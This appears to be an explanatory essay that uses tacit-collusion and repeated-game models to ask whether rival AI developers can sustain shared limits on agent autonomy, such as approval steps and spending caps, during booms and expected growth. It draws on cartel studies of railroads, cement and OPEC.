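# Demand growth, booms and busts: whether AI developers can sustain restraint on agent autonomy in a fast-growing market

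## How restraint among rivals can hold without a contract

AI agents are systems that use tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to pursue a goal over many steps. Developers have to decide how much their agents may do before a person approves the next step, while competing with each other for the same customers. The market is growing fast. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Does growth like that make it easier or harder for rival developers to keep limits on agent autonomy?

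Some limits already exist as product features. The most familiar is approval before an action that is hard to undo. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and found that command-line agents ask for confirmation before they edit files or execute commands, while several browser agents stop only for risky steps such as logging in or paying. Another limit is a spending cap. Under the *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a proposed open standard for purchases by agents, a user who will be away signs an authorization in advance, such as an instruction to buy two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. A developer could also limit how long an agent runs without anyone checking on it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the 99.9th percentile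 for the length of one stretch of work rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

Developers set different limits on what their agents may do without human approval. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for instance, asks before it completes a purchase, whereas Perplexity's browser agent Comet continues on its own once the user has started it. *Autonomy restraint* means a limit of this kind that a developer keeps on condition that rivals keep theirs. *Deviation* means selling or using more autonomous agents while rivals still hold back. Nothing in the Index suggests that any developer's limit depends on what its rivals do. Only conditional limits raise the economic puzzle, because no theory of cooperation is needed to explain a company that would require approval for payments whatever its rivals did.

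The temptation to deviate is visible in usage data. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, but users can switch the approvals off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure was above 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had changed how they supervised it rather than simply stopped. These figures cover one company's product, used mostly for programming. Still, Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If that holds for other developers, one of them might be able to deviate by changing a default setting, without waiting for a better model.

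No contract prevents AI developers from loosening their limits on agent autonomy. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in 2026 commits them to safety controls and audits, but it sets no penalties, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points out. The same paper models competing AI laboratories and finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Limits are therefore most valuable when several developers keep them at once, and without penalties, developers need reasons of self-interest to keep them.

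### The repeated game

Economists' standard account of how rivals cooperate without a written agreement was developed for prices. In *tacit collusion*, competing firms keep prices above the competitive level with no agreement, and possibly without communicating at all. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, explains this as a repeated game, in which firms meet in the same market again and again. Each firm could cut its price today and take customers from the others, but it expects that a cut would set off retaliation, so it keeps its price up to avoid losing high profits later.

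No published work appears to apply this theory to agent autonomy, so extending it from prices to limits on agents is an inference. The mathematics still applies, but the analogy fails at one point, discussed below.

A *period* is the time rivals need to notice a deviation and respond to it. A firm's profit per period is C when all firms hold back, D when it alone deviates, and N when no firm holds back. The *discount factor*, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit next period, and it lies between 0 and 1. The *punishment* for a deviation is the simplest one available, in which every firm permanently abandons restraint.

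A firm that keeps its limits earns C in every period. The value of that stream today is

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ).

A firm that deviates earns D once and N ever after:

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN / (1 − δ).

Restraint holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

This is the *incentive constraint*, and the fraction on the right is the *critical discount factor*, the lowest δ at which restraint can hold. Suppose a developer earns 10 per period when everyone holds back, 16 when it alone deviates, and 6 when nobody holds back. The critical discount factor is (16 − 10) / (16 − 6) = 0.6. At δ = 0.8, restraint is worth 50 and deviation 40, so the developer holds back. At δ = 0.5, restraint is worth 20 and deviation 22, so it deviates.

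The constraint can also take a form that shows the trade more plainly:

D − C ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (C − N).

The left side is the gain from deviating now, which is 6 in the example. The right side is the profit the firm forfeits by deviating, 4 in every later period, discounted to today. At δ = 0.6, the multiplier δ / (1 − δ) equals 1.5, so the forfeited profit is worth 6 today and the firm is indifferent.

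A real company's δ depends on the interest rate and on the chance that there will be a next period. At an interest rate of R per period, money next period is worth 1 / (1 + R) today. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses only the chance of a next period. Players in its game choose a safe or an unsafe move in each round, and from the fifth round on the game ends after each round with probability 0.2, which makes δ equal to 0.8. For a developer that pays 10 percent interest a year and has a 70 percent chance of still being in the market a year from now, δ is 0.7 / 1.1, or about 0.64, if rivals need a year to notice and respond. Restraint then just holds with the profits above. If the same developer's rivals need two years, δ falls to about 0.40 and restraint fails.

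Ivaldi and colleagues add two requirements for the threat of punishment that sustains restraint. The punishment has to hurt enough, which the formula covers, and the other firms must want to carry it out. Developers of agents would normally meet the second requirement easily, because once a rival has removed its approval steps and is taking customers, the obvious commercial response is to do the same. But a developer that dreads accidents might keep its limits even after a rival had abandoned its own, which would be good for its users but would weaken the threat.

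When δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N), restraint is possible but not guaranteed. The same firms could also expect from the first day that their rivals won't hold back, and so never hold back themselves. The theory gives little basis for predicting which outcome a given industry will reach.

People seem less likely to sustain restraint when the critical discount factor is higher, even if their actual discount factor, δ, still exceeds it. In theory, the size of the margin shouldn't matter. If the critical value is 0.6, a firm with δ = 0.61 should hold back as reliably as one with δ = 0.95. Bruttel (2009), in *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?*, had pairs of participants set prices in two versions of a repeated game. Participants deviated from collusion significantly more often in the version with the higher critical value, although the actual discount factor was above the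 critical one in both. Boards of directors may behave differently from laboratory participants, but the finding is a reason to treat the critical discount factor as a measure of how fragile restraint is, and to care about anything that raises it, even when δ remains above it.

### How the number of rivals enters

The textbook case has identical firms selling identical products and competing only on price. There the three profits take a very simple form. If n firms share a total collusive profit π equally, each earns C = π/n. A firm that shaves its price by a cent takes the whole market, so D = π. Afterwards the price war drives profit to nothing, so N = 0. Putting these into the incentive constraint gives

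δ ≥ (π − π/n) / π = 1 − 1/n.

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, three need 0.67, and five need 0.8. Each additional rival makes collusion harder to sustain because it reduces the share of collusive profit a firm would lose by cheating and increases the share it could gain. Ivaldi and colleagues calculate that going from two firms to three cuts the highest interest rate at which collusion survives from 100 percent per period to 50 percent. They also show that when shares are unequal, a firm with a share s of the collusive profit needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s, so the smallest firm is the most likely to cheat. A developer with a tenth of the market would need a discount factor of 0.9.

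The market for agents fits this case badly, so 1 − 1/n is more useful as a benchmark than as an estimate. Products differ, customers' data and habits tie them to one supplier, and a developer that dropped its approval steps would win some of its rivals' customers but not all of them at once. In the running example D is 16, whereas it would be 20 for two identical price-setters earning 10 each. Profit also would not fall to zero once every developer had dropped its limits, and this difference matters more than it may seem.

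### Restraint has to pay

In the second form of the constraint, the profit that a deviation forfeits is C − N per period. This is positive in a price cartel, because firms raise prices together to earn more than they would by competing. It may not be positive for limits on autonomy. An agent that asks for permission is slower and does less, so some customers will pay less for it or not buy it. If all developers removed their limits together, they might all sell more.

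In that case N is larger than C, and the constraint cannot hold, because a firm gains both when it deviates and in the periods that follow. If C stays at 10 and D at 16, raising N from 6 to 9 raises the critical discount factor from 0.6 to 0.86. At N = 10 it reaches 1, and beyond that no discount factor is high enough. Patience doesn't help, because a patient firm gives more weight to a future in which it would rather be free of the limit. Growth doesn't help either, because it multiplies a future benefit of restraint that is zero or negative.

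Shared limits therefore raise profits only if the accidents, liability or lost trust they prevent would cost the firms more than the forgone sales. In an invented example, counting sales alone, two developers each earn 10 per period when both keep limits and 12 when neither does, while a developer that drops its limits alone earns 19. Suppose each unrestrained developer also costs both firms 3 per period, because its agents' mishaps frighten customers away from agents in general. A lone deviator then nets 16, and if both drop their limits, the two sources of mishaps reduce each firm's profit to 6. These are the profits in the running example. Without the damage to trust, both firms would earn more by dropping their limits together, so they would have no reason to cooperate on restraint.

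Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, arrive at a condition of the same kind in a model of AI development. Their subject is *pacing*, the deliberate slowing of AI capabilities, which is a different thing from limiting what agents may do. Two firms choose how fast to advance. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits permanently. Leaving disaster aside, profits rise when both advance together, so joint racing pays better than joint pacing, the equivalent of N above C. Danger can reverse the order. For firms that start level with each other and with the state of safety research, pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

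effective hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β),

where the effective hazard summarizes the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race, g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the top speed of development, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If racing makes profits grow by 10 percent a year and safety research moves at half the top speed, the hazard has to be at least 5 percent a year. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. In a middle range racing and pacing can both occur, and high risk leaves only pacing.

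The evidence that real developers of agents meet the condition is thin, and some of it is opinion. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats responsible development as a collective action problem, in which each company would prefer that all act responsibly but competition pushes each one not to. This description applies only if companies want lower risk. The paper says that many do, but presents this as a belief. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) is more cautious. It says companies may have a profit motive for safety if customers demand it or if they fear costly regulation, but that fierce competition may distort even that motive.

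Payments are perhaps the best candidate. The *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* warns that, without proof of what a user authorized, people will be reluctant to let agents spend their money and banks may hesitate to approve the transactions. If so, a limit on spending could enlarge the market, though this is the promoters' own case for their standard. The case is weaker for routine programming. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible, and most actions look low-risk, so the typical approval step prevents little harm. A rare error could still do serious damage, and an average is almost no guide to how much. C might well exceed N for payments but not for editing code, in which case it would be a mistake to reach a single verdict on "autonomy".

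A company may also care about more than money. If its owners or staff dislike the risk that unrestrained agents pose to other people, they will see N and D as lower, which makes the constraint easier to satisfy.

The economics of collusion also has a different purpose, because it treats collusion as a harm. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2007), in a later chapter with the same title as their report, define tacit collusion as rivals' ability to coordinate without an explicit agreement and so raise their profits at consumers' expense. The chapter is meant to help authorities judge which mergers make this more likely. For agents, the same mathematics is used to assess whether a safety limit survives. The collapse of a price cartel gives buyers lower prices, whereas the collapse of restraint on autonomy gives buyers agents that do more but exposes them and everyone else to accidents. The threat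 of collapse that holds the arrangement together is therefore also a threat to people outside it. A limit that protects the public and one that developers keep because it spares them the cost of competing can satisfy the formula equally well.

Market size does not enter the incentive constraint, so in this respect a large market for agents is no better or worse for restraint than a small one. Multiplying C, D and N by ten leaves the critical discount factor at 0.6, and Ivaldi and colleagues note the same for the price-setting case. Changes in demand over time do matter, because high demand today raises the gain from deviating now, whereas expected growth raises the future profit that a deviation forfeits.

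## The case that high demand breaks restraint

A firm gains more from undercutting its rivals when there are more customers to take from them. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986), Rotemberg and Saloner modeled collusion as a repeated game, or supergame, in which demand rises and falls. They concluded that collusion is hardest to sustain in a *boom*, which in their model is a period when demand is above its expected future level. Many economists had believed the opposite. An earlier version of the paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), quotes the economist F. M. Scherer, who wrote that price cutting spreads most when business turns bad.

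The corresponding claim for AI agents is that developers will find limits on autonomy hardest to keep when customers most want autonomous agents. This is an inference from a theory about prices, and some parts of that theory apply to AI agents better than others.

### A temptation that grows and a threat that does not

The model adds varying demand to the textbook case of n identical firms that compete only on price, each able to produce any quantity at a constant cost per unit. At the start of each period, all the firms learn how strong demand is, then set their prices simultaneously. Demand is drawn independently each period from the same distribution, so this period's demand doesn't help predict the next period's. Undercutting still sets off a permanent price war that reduces profits to zero.

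Suppose all the firms charge the price a monopolist would choose, and each earns π(θ) when demand is θ. A firm that undercuts the others earns nπ(θ), so its gain from cheating is (n − 1)π(θ). This gain rises with θ. The punishment, K, is the discounted value of the collusive profits the firm would have earned in future:

K = [δ / (1 − δ)] × (average future profit per period).

K does not depend on today's demand, because the firm would suffer the punishment in later periods, and expected demand in those periods is the same whether the market is now in a boom or a slump. Full collusion therefore holds only while (n − 1)π(θ) ≤ K, and it fails when demand rises above a cutoff level.

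Ivaldi and colleagues reduce this to two firms and two levels of demand. Demand is either 1 + ε or 1 − ε times its average, with equal probability, so ε measures the size of the swings. In a boom, each firm earns 1 + ε times its average profit by colluding, and could gain the same amount again by taking its rival's share. What it would forfeit is its average profit multiplied by δ / (1 − δ). Full collusion survives the boom if δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1 + ε, which rearranges to

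δ ≥ (1 + ε) / (2 + ε).

With steady demand, ε is 0 and the critical discount factor for two firms is 0.5, the usual benchmark. When demand swings by half in either direction, ε is 0.5 and the critical value rises to 0.6. Average demand is the same in both cases, but slumps don't offset booms because a firm needs only one good opportunity to cheat. With five firms, the same swings raise the critical value from 0.8 to about 0.86.

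Permanent punishment is a strong assumption, and Rotemberg and Saloner concede that it is less convincing where the firms in an industry change over time. They therefore use lower discount factors in their numerical examples. Firms also enter and leave the market for agents, so it would be reasonable to use lower discount factors there too.

### Lower prices, not a price war

In the main version of the paper's model, no firm cheats or is punished. The firms see that undercutting the monopoly price would be too tempting in a boom, so they all lower their prices just enough to remove the temptation. Economists often cite the paper for a prediction that price wars break out in booms, a misreading that its title encourages. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of research on cartels, calls this prediction the model's counterintuitive implication, though it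 puts "price wars" in quotation marks and notes that the cartel adjusts its price to prevent cheating.

When demand is below the cutoff, the firms charge the monopoly price. Above it, each firm can earn at most K / (n − 1), however strong demand becomes. To keep profit at that level as demand grows, the firms must steadily lower their price.

An example shows how large the reduction can be. Suppose two firms would each earn 5 in a slump and 15 in a boom if they colluded fully, and their discount factor is 0.55. That is below the critical value of 0.6, so they can't sustain 15. If each earns x in a boom instead, average future profit is (5 + x) / 2. The multiplier δ / (1 − δ) is about 1.22, so x can be no larger than 1.22 × (5 + x) / 2, which gives a maximum of about 7.9. If demand follows a straight line and production costs nothing, the firms have to cut their boom price by about 69 percent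 to lower profits that far. They still earn more than in the slump, and far more than they would by competing.

Lower profits in booms make future collusion less valuable. This weakens the punishment for cheating, so the firms have to concede still more. Rotemberg and Saloner solve for the cutoff at which the concessions and the punishment are consistent. Some collusion survives in every state of demand as long as δ is above 1 − 1/n, the usual threshold when demand doesn't fluctuate.

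Collusion collapses only if firms are also assumed to have to choose between the monopoly price and full competition. Rotemberg and Saloner consider this variant too, and find it appealing because the strategies are simpler. Firms that know they can't sustain the monopoly price in a boom expect competition, so they compete. They then lose all the boom profit that intermediate prices would have preserved, which leaves them less to lose by cheating at other times. In the example, the two firms would now earn 5 in slumps and nothing in booms, an average of 2.5. At a discount factor of 0.55, the punishment for cheating falls to about 3.1, less than the 5 gained by cheating in a slump, so the firms can't collude in slumps either.

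### Limits that bend and limits that break

Whether developers would loosen a shared limit or abandon it depends on the kind of limit. They can loosen some limits gradually. If every developer's agents could spend no more than $200 without approval, developers might raise the cap to $300 or $500 during a boom. They could also let agents run unattended for longer, or shorten the list of actions that need a person's consent. But if the rule is that an agent must never send money without confirmation, developers can loosen it only by making exceptions.

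The running example, with C = 10, D = 16 and N = 6, shows how much demand it would take. Let demand today be θ times its expected future level, and let today's profits rise in proportion. With δ = 0.7, full restraint holds if

6θ ≤ (0.7 / 0.3) × 4 ≈ 9.33,

so it survives until demand exceeds about 1.56 times its expected future level. The calculation assumes that such booms are rare enough to leave the average future profit unchanged.

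When demand is twice the expected level, the gain from deviating is 12 and the forfeited profit is still 9.33. Developers who share an adjustable limit could loosen it together until the gain fell to 9.33. If the gain shrinks in proportion to the remaining restraint, they would have to give up a little over a fifth of their restraint, or almost half if demand were three times the expected level. Developers who share an all-or-nothing rule would lose all their restraint as soon as demand passed 1.56 times the expected level.

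The cutoff is very sensitive to the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Highest demand at which full restraint survives, relative to expected future demand |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.56 |
| 0.8 | 2.67 |
| 0.9 | 6.00 |

A patient developer could sit through an enormous boom, whereas one near the critical discount factor has no room at all.

Loosening a limit during a boom is better than abandoning it, but it may be harder to coordinate. Rotemberg and Saloner assume that firms find the most profitable arrangement, which requires them all to settle on the same lower price each time demand changes. Developers who don't discuss their limits would have to guess the same new spending cap. If one chose $500 while the others chose $300, the others might think it had broken from the shared limit. A flat rule such as "always ask before paying" avoids this problem because everybody can tell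 whether a rival follows it. The rules that are easiest to share without an agreement may therefore be the ones that fail completely in a boom.

In the model, firms return to the monopoly price when demand falls back to normal. Developers seem less likely to restore their limits after a boom, because a company that has built its accounting around an agent that pays invoices unattended will not want to go back to approving payments.

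The argument also holds only if the temptation to cheat grows with demand, which it doesn't always do. Rotemberg and Saloner give a counterexample for firms that choose how much to produce rather than what to charge. Suppose a boom gives each firm more existing customers but no larger pool of extra sales to win by cheating. A cheater gains the same extra sales but has to give its lower price to more existing customers, so the boom makes cheating less attractive. Similarly, if many of an AI developer's customers value approval steps for agents, and only a fixed group of enthusiasts would switch suppliers to avoid them, growth among the cautious customers could make removing those steps less attractive. However, Rotemberg and Saloner find that when demand and costs are linear, the temptation rises with demand even when firms choose quantities.

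### Railroads, cars and cement

Rotemberg and Saloner's most detailed case is the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railroads that carried freight from Chicago toward the East Coast in the 1880s. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, had used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the cartel's prices switched between collusive and competitive levels. Rotemberg and Saloner compared his estimates with measures of demand for each year. Ships on the Great Lakes competed with the railroads, so more grain went by rail when the lakes were frozen.

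| Year | Index of departures from the cartel | Wheat carried by rail (million bushels) | Days the lakes were closed, April to December | US grain harvest (1880 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0.00 | 4.13 | 35 | 100 |
| 1881 | 0.44 | 7.68 | 69 | 76 |
| 1882 | 0.21 | 2.39 | 35 | 100 |
| 1883 | 0.00 | 2.59 | 58 | 97 |
| 1884 | 0.40 | 5.90 | 58 | 110 |
| 1885 | 0.67 | 5.12 | 61 | 111 |
| 1886 | 0.06 | 2.21 | 50 | 105 |

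The worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, which were also the years of the heaviest rail traffic. Traffic might have been heavy only because the price wars made rail cheap, so the last two columns add the length of the lake closures and the size of the harvest as separate signs of demand. The lakes stayed closed longest in 1881 and 1885. They were closed as long in 1883 as in 1884, but only 1884 had a price war, and Rotemberg and Saloner point out that the harvest was 12 percent smaller in 1883 than in 1884.

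This is suggestive, but the explanation is flexible and there are only seven data points. The harvest accounts for the peace of 1883, but 1881 had the smallest harvest of all and a severe price war, which Rotemberg and Saloner attribute to the ice.

Later work on the same cartel supports other explanations. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, estimated several dynamic models to compare Rotemberg and Saloner's theory with one by Edward Green and Robert Porter, in which firms can't see what others charge or sell. When a firm's sales drop unexpectedly, it can't tell whether demand has weakened or someone has cheated, and a temporary price war follows. In this theory, price wars therefore come after unexpected falls in demand. Ellison found some support for it. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013) trace the cartel's unstable periods to mistaken expectations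 about the commodity market, and find that in stable periods its markups fit a theory in which firms foresee the cycle of demand. The railroads were the leading example for the claim that booms break collusion, but these findings make them weak evidence for it.

Drawing on a study by the economist Timothy Bresnahan, Rotemberg and Saloner report that American car production rose 45 percent in 1955 and fell 44 percent the next year. A model of competitive pricing fits the 1955 data best, while a model of collusion fits 1954 and 1956 best. National output fell 1 percent in 1954, then grew 7 percent in 1955 and 2 percent in 1956. The timing fits the theory, but with only one boom year, we can't tell whether the boom or something else that happened to carmakers in 1955 caused the change in pricing.

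Cement is a better test, partly because Scherer had named it as an industry whose cartels broke down in recessions. Rotemberg and Saloner compared yearly changes in cement's price, relative to other prices, with growth in national output from 1947 to 1981. For each extra percentage point of growth, the relative price of cement rose between 0.4 and 0.9 points less, depending on the price index used. It went up in the recession years 1954 and 1958 and down in the recoveries of 1955 and 1959. Cement output rises in good times, so weak demand probably doesn't explain the low prices. Rotemberg and Saloner acknowledge that new capacity could explain them, but doubt that producers would add enough in a boom to outpace demand.

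They also looked for the same pattern in 20 manufacturing industries from 1947 to 1978. In 7 of the 10 more concentrated industries, wages rose relative to prices when employment rose, which suggests that firms were cutting prices relative to costs. That was true of only 3 of the 10 less concentrated ones. The difference is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

### In the laboratory

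Field data leave room for argument because nobody can observe what would have happened in 1955 with weaker demand. In *The Role of Demand Information and Monitoring on Tacit Collusion*, Rojas (2012) tested the theory with paid participants. He reports that collusion fell dramatically when participants knew that unusually large demand was coming, and returned to high levels otherwise.

*The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, a draft by Rojas, describes the design in more detail. Students played in fixed pairs for 33 rounds, and in each round chose either a low output, which amounts to colluding, or a high one. Demand was medium with probability 0.6 and high or low with probability 0.2 each. In the treatment that matches Rotemberg and Saloner's assumptions, participants learned the level of demand before they chose. When demand was high, each player earned 26 if both colluded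 and 12.5 if neither did, while a lone cheater earned 43. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.75, cheating when demand was high gained 17 and forfeited about 16 in future earnings, so collusion should have narrowly failed. At medium demand, cheating gained only 5.

Both players colluded in about 42 percent of cases when demand was high, 52 percent when it was medium and 58 percent when it was low. In a second version, Rojas changed the payoffs so that collusion should have survived even a boom, since cheating in a boom gained a player 12 and forfeited about 22. The figures were then 65, 70 and 76 percent, in the same order. Booms reduced collusion in both versions, but by more in the first, where the theory predicts a drop, than in the second, where it predicts no change. Many pairs in the first version kept colluding in booms even though they had a reason not to. The draft's numbers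 deserve some caution, because the draft concludes that information about demand does not help collusion, whereas the published article concludes that it may help more than monitoring does.

The participants had only two choices, so the experiment tests the all-or-nothing variant and not the gradual lowering of prices. Its most encouraging result for restraint on agents is that pairs often went back to cooperating after a boom, even though in the theory the punishment for cheating lasts forever.

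### Slumps can break restraint too

The evidence across industries is mixed. *Country Cartels* (Bernhardt and Rastad, 2014) lists several studies that find collusion harder in booms and several that find it harder in downturns. It also cites a survey of 113 experts, most of whom thought price wars more likely when demand is low. The two largest production wars within OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, came in 1986 and 1997, when demand was very weak.

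Their explanation combines two features that Rotemberg and Saloner leave out. Cartel members have fixed costs to cover every period, and an extra dollar matters more to them when profits are low. When demand is weak, members become desperate for the extra revenue that cheating brings. When demand is strong, they are less desperate, but cheating is tempting for the reason Rotemberg and Saloner gave. Collusion is therefore easiest at moderate demand. Both features are necessary for this result. Without fixed costs, stronger demand always makes collusion harder, however much the members dislike risk.

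The model is about countries that sell commodities, but Bernhardt and Rastad note that firms with large debts may behave in the same way. Some AI developers might be in a similar position. One that has committed to years of data center payments could find it harder in a bad year than in a good one to turn away customers who want agents with fewer approval steps. If so, a slump in the market for agents would not make restraint easier.

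Levenstein and Suslow find that cheating occasionally breaks up cartels, but new entrants and failed bargaining among members do so more often.

### Booms that last

The most obvious objection to Rotemberg and Saloner is that real demand in one period depends on demand in the period before. A strong year for agents usually makes the following year look better too. When it does, a firm that cheats in a boom also forfeits more future profit, so the punishment is no longer constant.

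In *Correlated Demand Shocks and Price Wars During Booms*, Kandori (1991) examined the model when demand shocks are correlated over time. He found that collusive prices still fall in booms if the discount factor and the number of firms meet certain conditions. A summary of the article, *Kandori (1991)* (2005), describes two cases that meet these conditions.

In one case, the discount factor is only just above 1 − 1/n, so collusion is barely possible. The two-firm example shows why persistence then makes no difference. At a discount factor of 0.55, each firm could earn about 7.9 in a boom. As the discount factor falls toward 0.5, that figure falls toward 5, which is what the firms earn in a slump. Profits end up the same in every state of demand, so a firm has the same future profit to lose whether or not it expects the boom to continue.

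The other case has very many firms, all so patient that the next few periods hardly matter to them compared with the distant future. A boom today does not affect average demand decades from now.

Persistent demand does help sustain collusion in a market with a handful of moderately patient developers, which lies between these cases. In the two-firm example, where demand swings by half, the critical discount factor for full collusion is about 0.53 if demand has a 0.9 probability of staying at its current level from one period to the next. It was 0.6 when each period's demand was independent of the last, and it would be 0.5 if demand never changed. Persistence removes most of the damage that booms do to collusion, but not all of it, because every boom in the model eventually ends.

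High demand therefore threatens restraint most where a developer can profit for a long time before rivals notice and react. Interest costs and uncertain survival give the developer discussed earlier a yearly discount factor of about 0.64. In the running example, if rivals need a year to react, its restraint fails once demand is about 1.17 times its expected future level. If they need only a month, its monthly discount factor is about 0.96, and demand would have to be about 17 times its expected future level. A year-long boom would also continue for eleven months after rivals reacted, so the deviator would lose much of the profit from the boom.

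Rotemberg and Saloner acknowledge a limit to their result. They remark in their conclusion that if firms knew future demand would also be high, the threat of losing those future profits might be enough to make them collude now.

### Sales too large to forgo

The argument is strongest for AI agent developers that face high demand now but are unsure they will survive. Customers are choosing agents today and will pay for ones that finish the job without asking. A developer that keeps its approval steps gives up revenue this quarter in return for a share of a calmer market later, when it may no longer be in business. If its yearly discount factor is 0.64 and its rivals are slow to react, dropping those steps becomes more profitable once the market is just 17 percent above its expected future level. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity has doubled. This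 measures use, not profit, but a developer that regarded even a fraction of such a jump as temporary would be past the cutoff.

Restraint could also fail before the boom arrives. Rotemberg and Saloner suggest that the railroads could judge by midwinter, from the thickness of the ice, whether the lakes would open late. If the railroads foresaw a long closure, they expected a price war, so each had little to lose by cutting its rates at once. Developers could reason the same way about an all-or-nothing limit, such as requiring approval for payments. If each developer believes that everyone will drop the requirement once large corporate customers start buying heavily, then keeping it now won't preserve restraint later, and each does best to drop it before the others do.

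A developer can follow this logic without being reckless. It may prefer a market in which every agent asks before spending money, and still conclude that this year's sales are worth more to it than its future share of that market.

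## The case that expected growth protects restraint

In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms can't use a strong year to predict the next one. Real demand usually rises for a while and then falls, and firms have some idea which is coming. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, therefore replaced random demand with a cycle that all firms know in advance. They too find that a firm gains most from cheating when demand is high. But they conclude that firms find it hardest to collude in recessions, because the profits that a price war would destroy are then relatively low.

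If the same is true of AI agents, developers have more reason to keep shared limits on autonomy when they expect the market to grow than when they expect it to shrink, even if current demand is the same. This extends a theory about prices to limits on agents.

### Equal demand, different futures

Fabra (2003), in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, explains the model by comparing two moments with the same level of demand, one when demand is rising and one when it is falling. A firm gains the same amount from cheating at either moment, but it loses more when demand is rising, because profits will be high in the next few periods, which carry the most weight.

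Suppose two firms compete only on price, and their joint profit under full collusion follows a four-period cycle of 60, 100, 140 and 100. A firm that undercuts its rival gains the rival's half of today's profit but loses its own half of all future profit, because the price war that follows leaves both firms with nothing. Since the gain and the loss are each half of joint profit, collusion holds whenever the discounted value of future joint profit is at least as large as joint profit today.

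Suppose δ is 0.5 and joint profit is 100 and rising. The next four periods are worth

0.5 × 140 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.125 × 60 + 0.0625 × 100 = 108.75.

Each repeat of the cycle is worth a sixteenth of the one before, so the total is 108.75 / (1 − 1/16) = 116. That is more than 100, so collusion holds. When joint profit is 100 and falling, the same calculation gives 84, so collusion fails.

| Stage of the cycle | Joint profit today | Discounted future joint profit at δ = 0.5 | Lowest δ at which full collusion holds |
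|---|---|---|---|
| Trough | 60 | 108 | 0.36 |
| Rising | 100 | 116 | 0.46 |
| Peak | 140 | 92 | 0.60 |
| Falling | 100 | 84 | 0.54 |

Each row assumes that the firms collude fully in every later period. To collude fully throughout the cycle, they need a discount factor of about 0.60, the value required at the peak.

At δ = 0.5 the firms would do worse than the table suggests, because the figure of 116 includes profit from a peak at which full collusion fails. The firms can foresee that failure, so they have less to lose by cheating even while demand is rising. If they lower their prices in each period just enough to remove the temptation to cheat, the most they can earn together is 60 in every period, as though the market were always at its trough. An expected fall in demand can therefore weaken cooperation well before demand falls.

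The advantage of rising demand doesn't depend on these numbers. Fabra, adapting Haltiwanger and Harrington's proof, pairs any period of rising demand with the latest period of the decline in which demand is still at least as high. In the example, these are the two periods at 100. Demand between the two periods is at least as high as in the rising one, and after the second it is lower until the cycle climbs back. A firm in the rising period therefore faces high demand first and low demand later, while a firm in the falling period faces them in the opposite order. Because firms discount later profits, the first order is more valuable. A firm also gains at least as much by cheating in the falling period, so a rising period can never be the hardest one in which to collude.

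### The peak or just after it

Accounts of the model differ on when collusion is most fragile. Haltiwanger and Harrington place it in recessions, while Ivaldi and colleagues place it at the beginning of recessions, when demand is still high but declining. In the example above, collusion was most fragile at the peak.

The difference is partly one of definition, because Fabra counts the peak, after which demand falls, as the first period of the recession. But the period when collusion is hardest to sustain also varies with the shape of the cycle. According to Fabra, when firms have plenty of capacity, it may be the peak, the last period of the decline, or any period between them. If the example's cycle were 60, 100, 140 and 130, full collusion would require a discount factor of 0.57 at the peak and 0.59 in the period after it, when demand would still be almost as high but the drop to 60 would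 be only one period away.

The two papers also use the word *boom* differently. Lower demand usually follows a boom in Rotemberg and Saloner's sense, whereas higher demand follows one in Haltiwanger and Harrington's, as Fabra notes. So when Rotemberg and Saloner find collusion hardest in booms, they are describing something close to the peak of Haltiwanger and Harrington's cycle, and the two papers disagree much less than their conclusions suggest.

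The firms' prices show how both results can hold at once. Suppose the two firms in the original example have a discount factor of 0.52, too low for full collusion, and again lower their prices just enough to prevent cheating. Their joint profits are then about 60 at the trough, 81 when demand is rising, 78 at the peak and 75 when demand is falling. If the demand curve is a straight line, production costs nothing and only the number of customers changes over the cycle, the firms charge the full monopoly price at the trough, 57 percent of it when demand is rising, 34 percent at the peak and 50 percent when demand is falling.

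The price is lowest at the peak, as Rotemberg and Saloner would expect. It is also lower when demand is falling than when it is rising, even with the same number of customers. Haltiwanger and Harrington report both patterns, with prices moving against demand for a range of discount factors.

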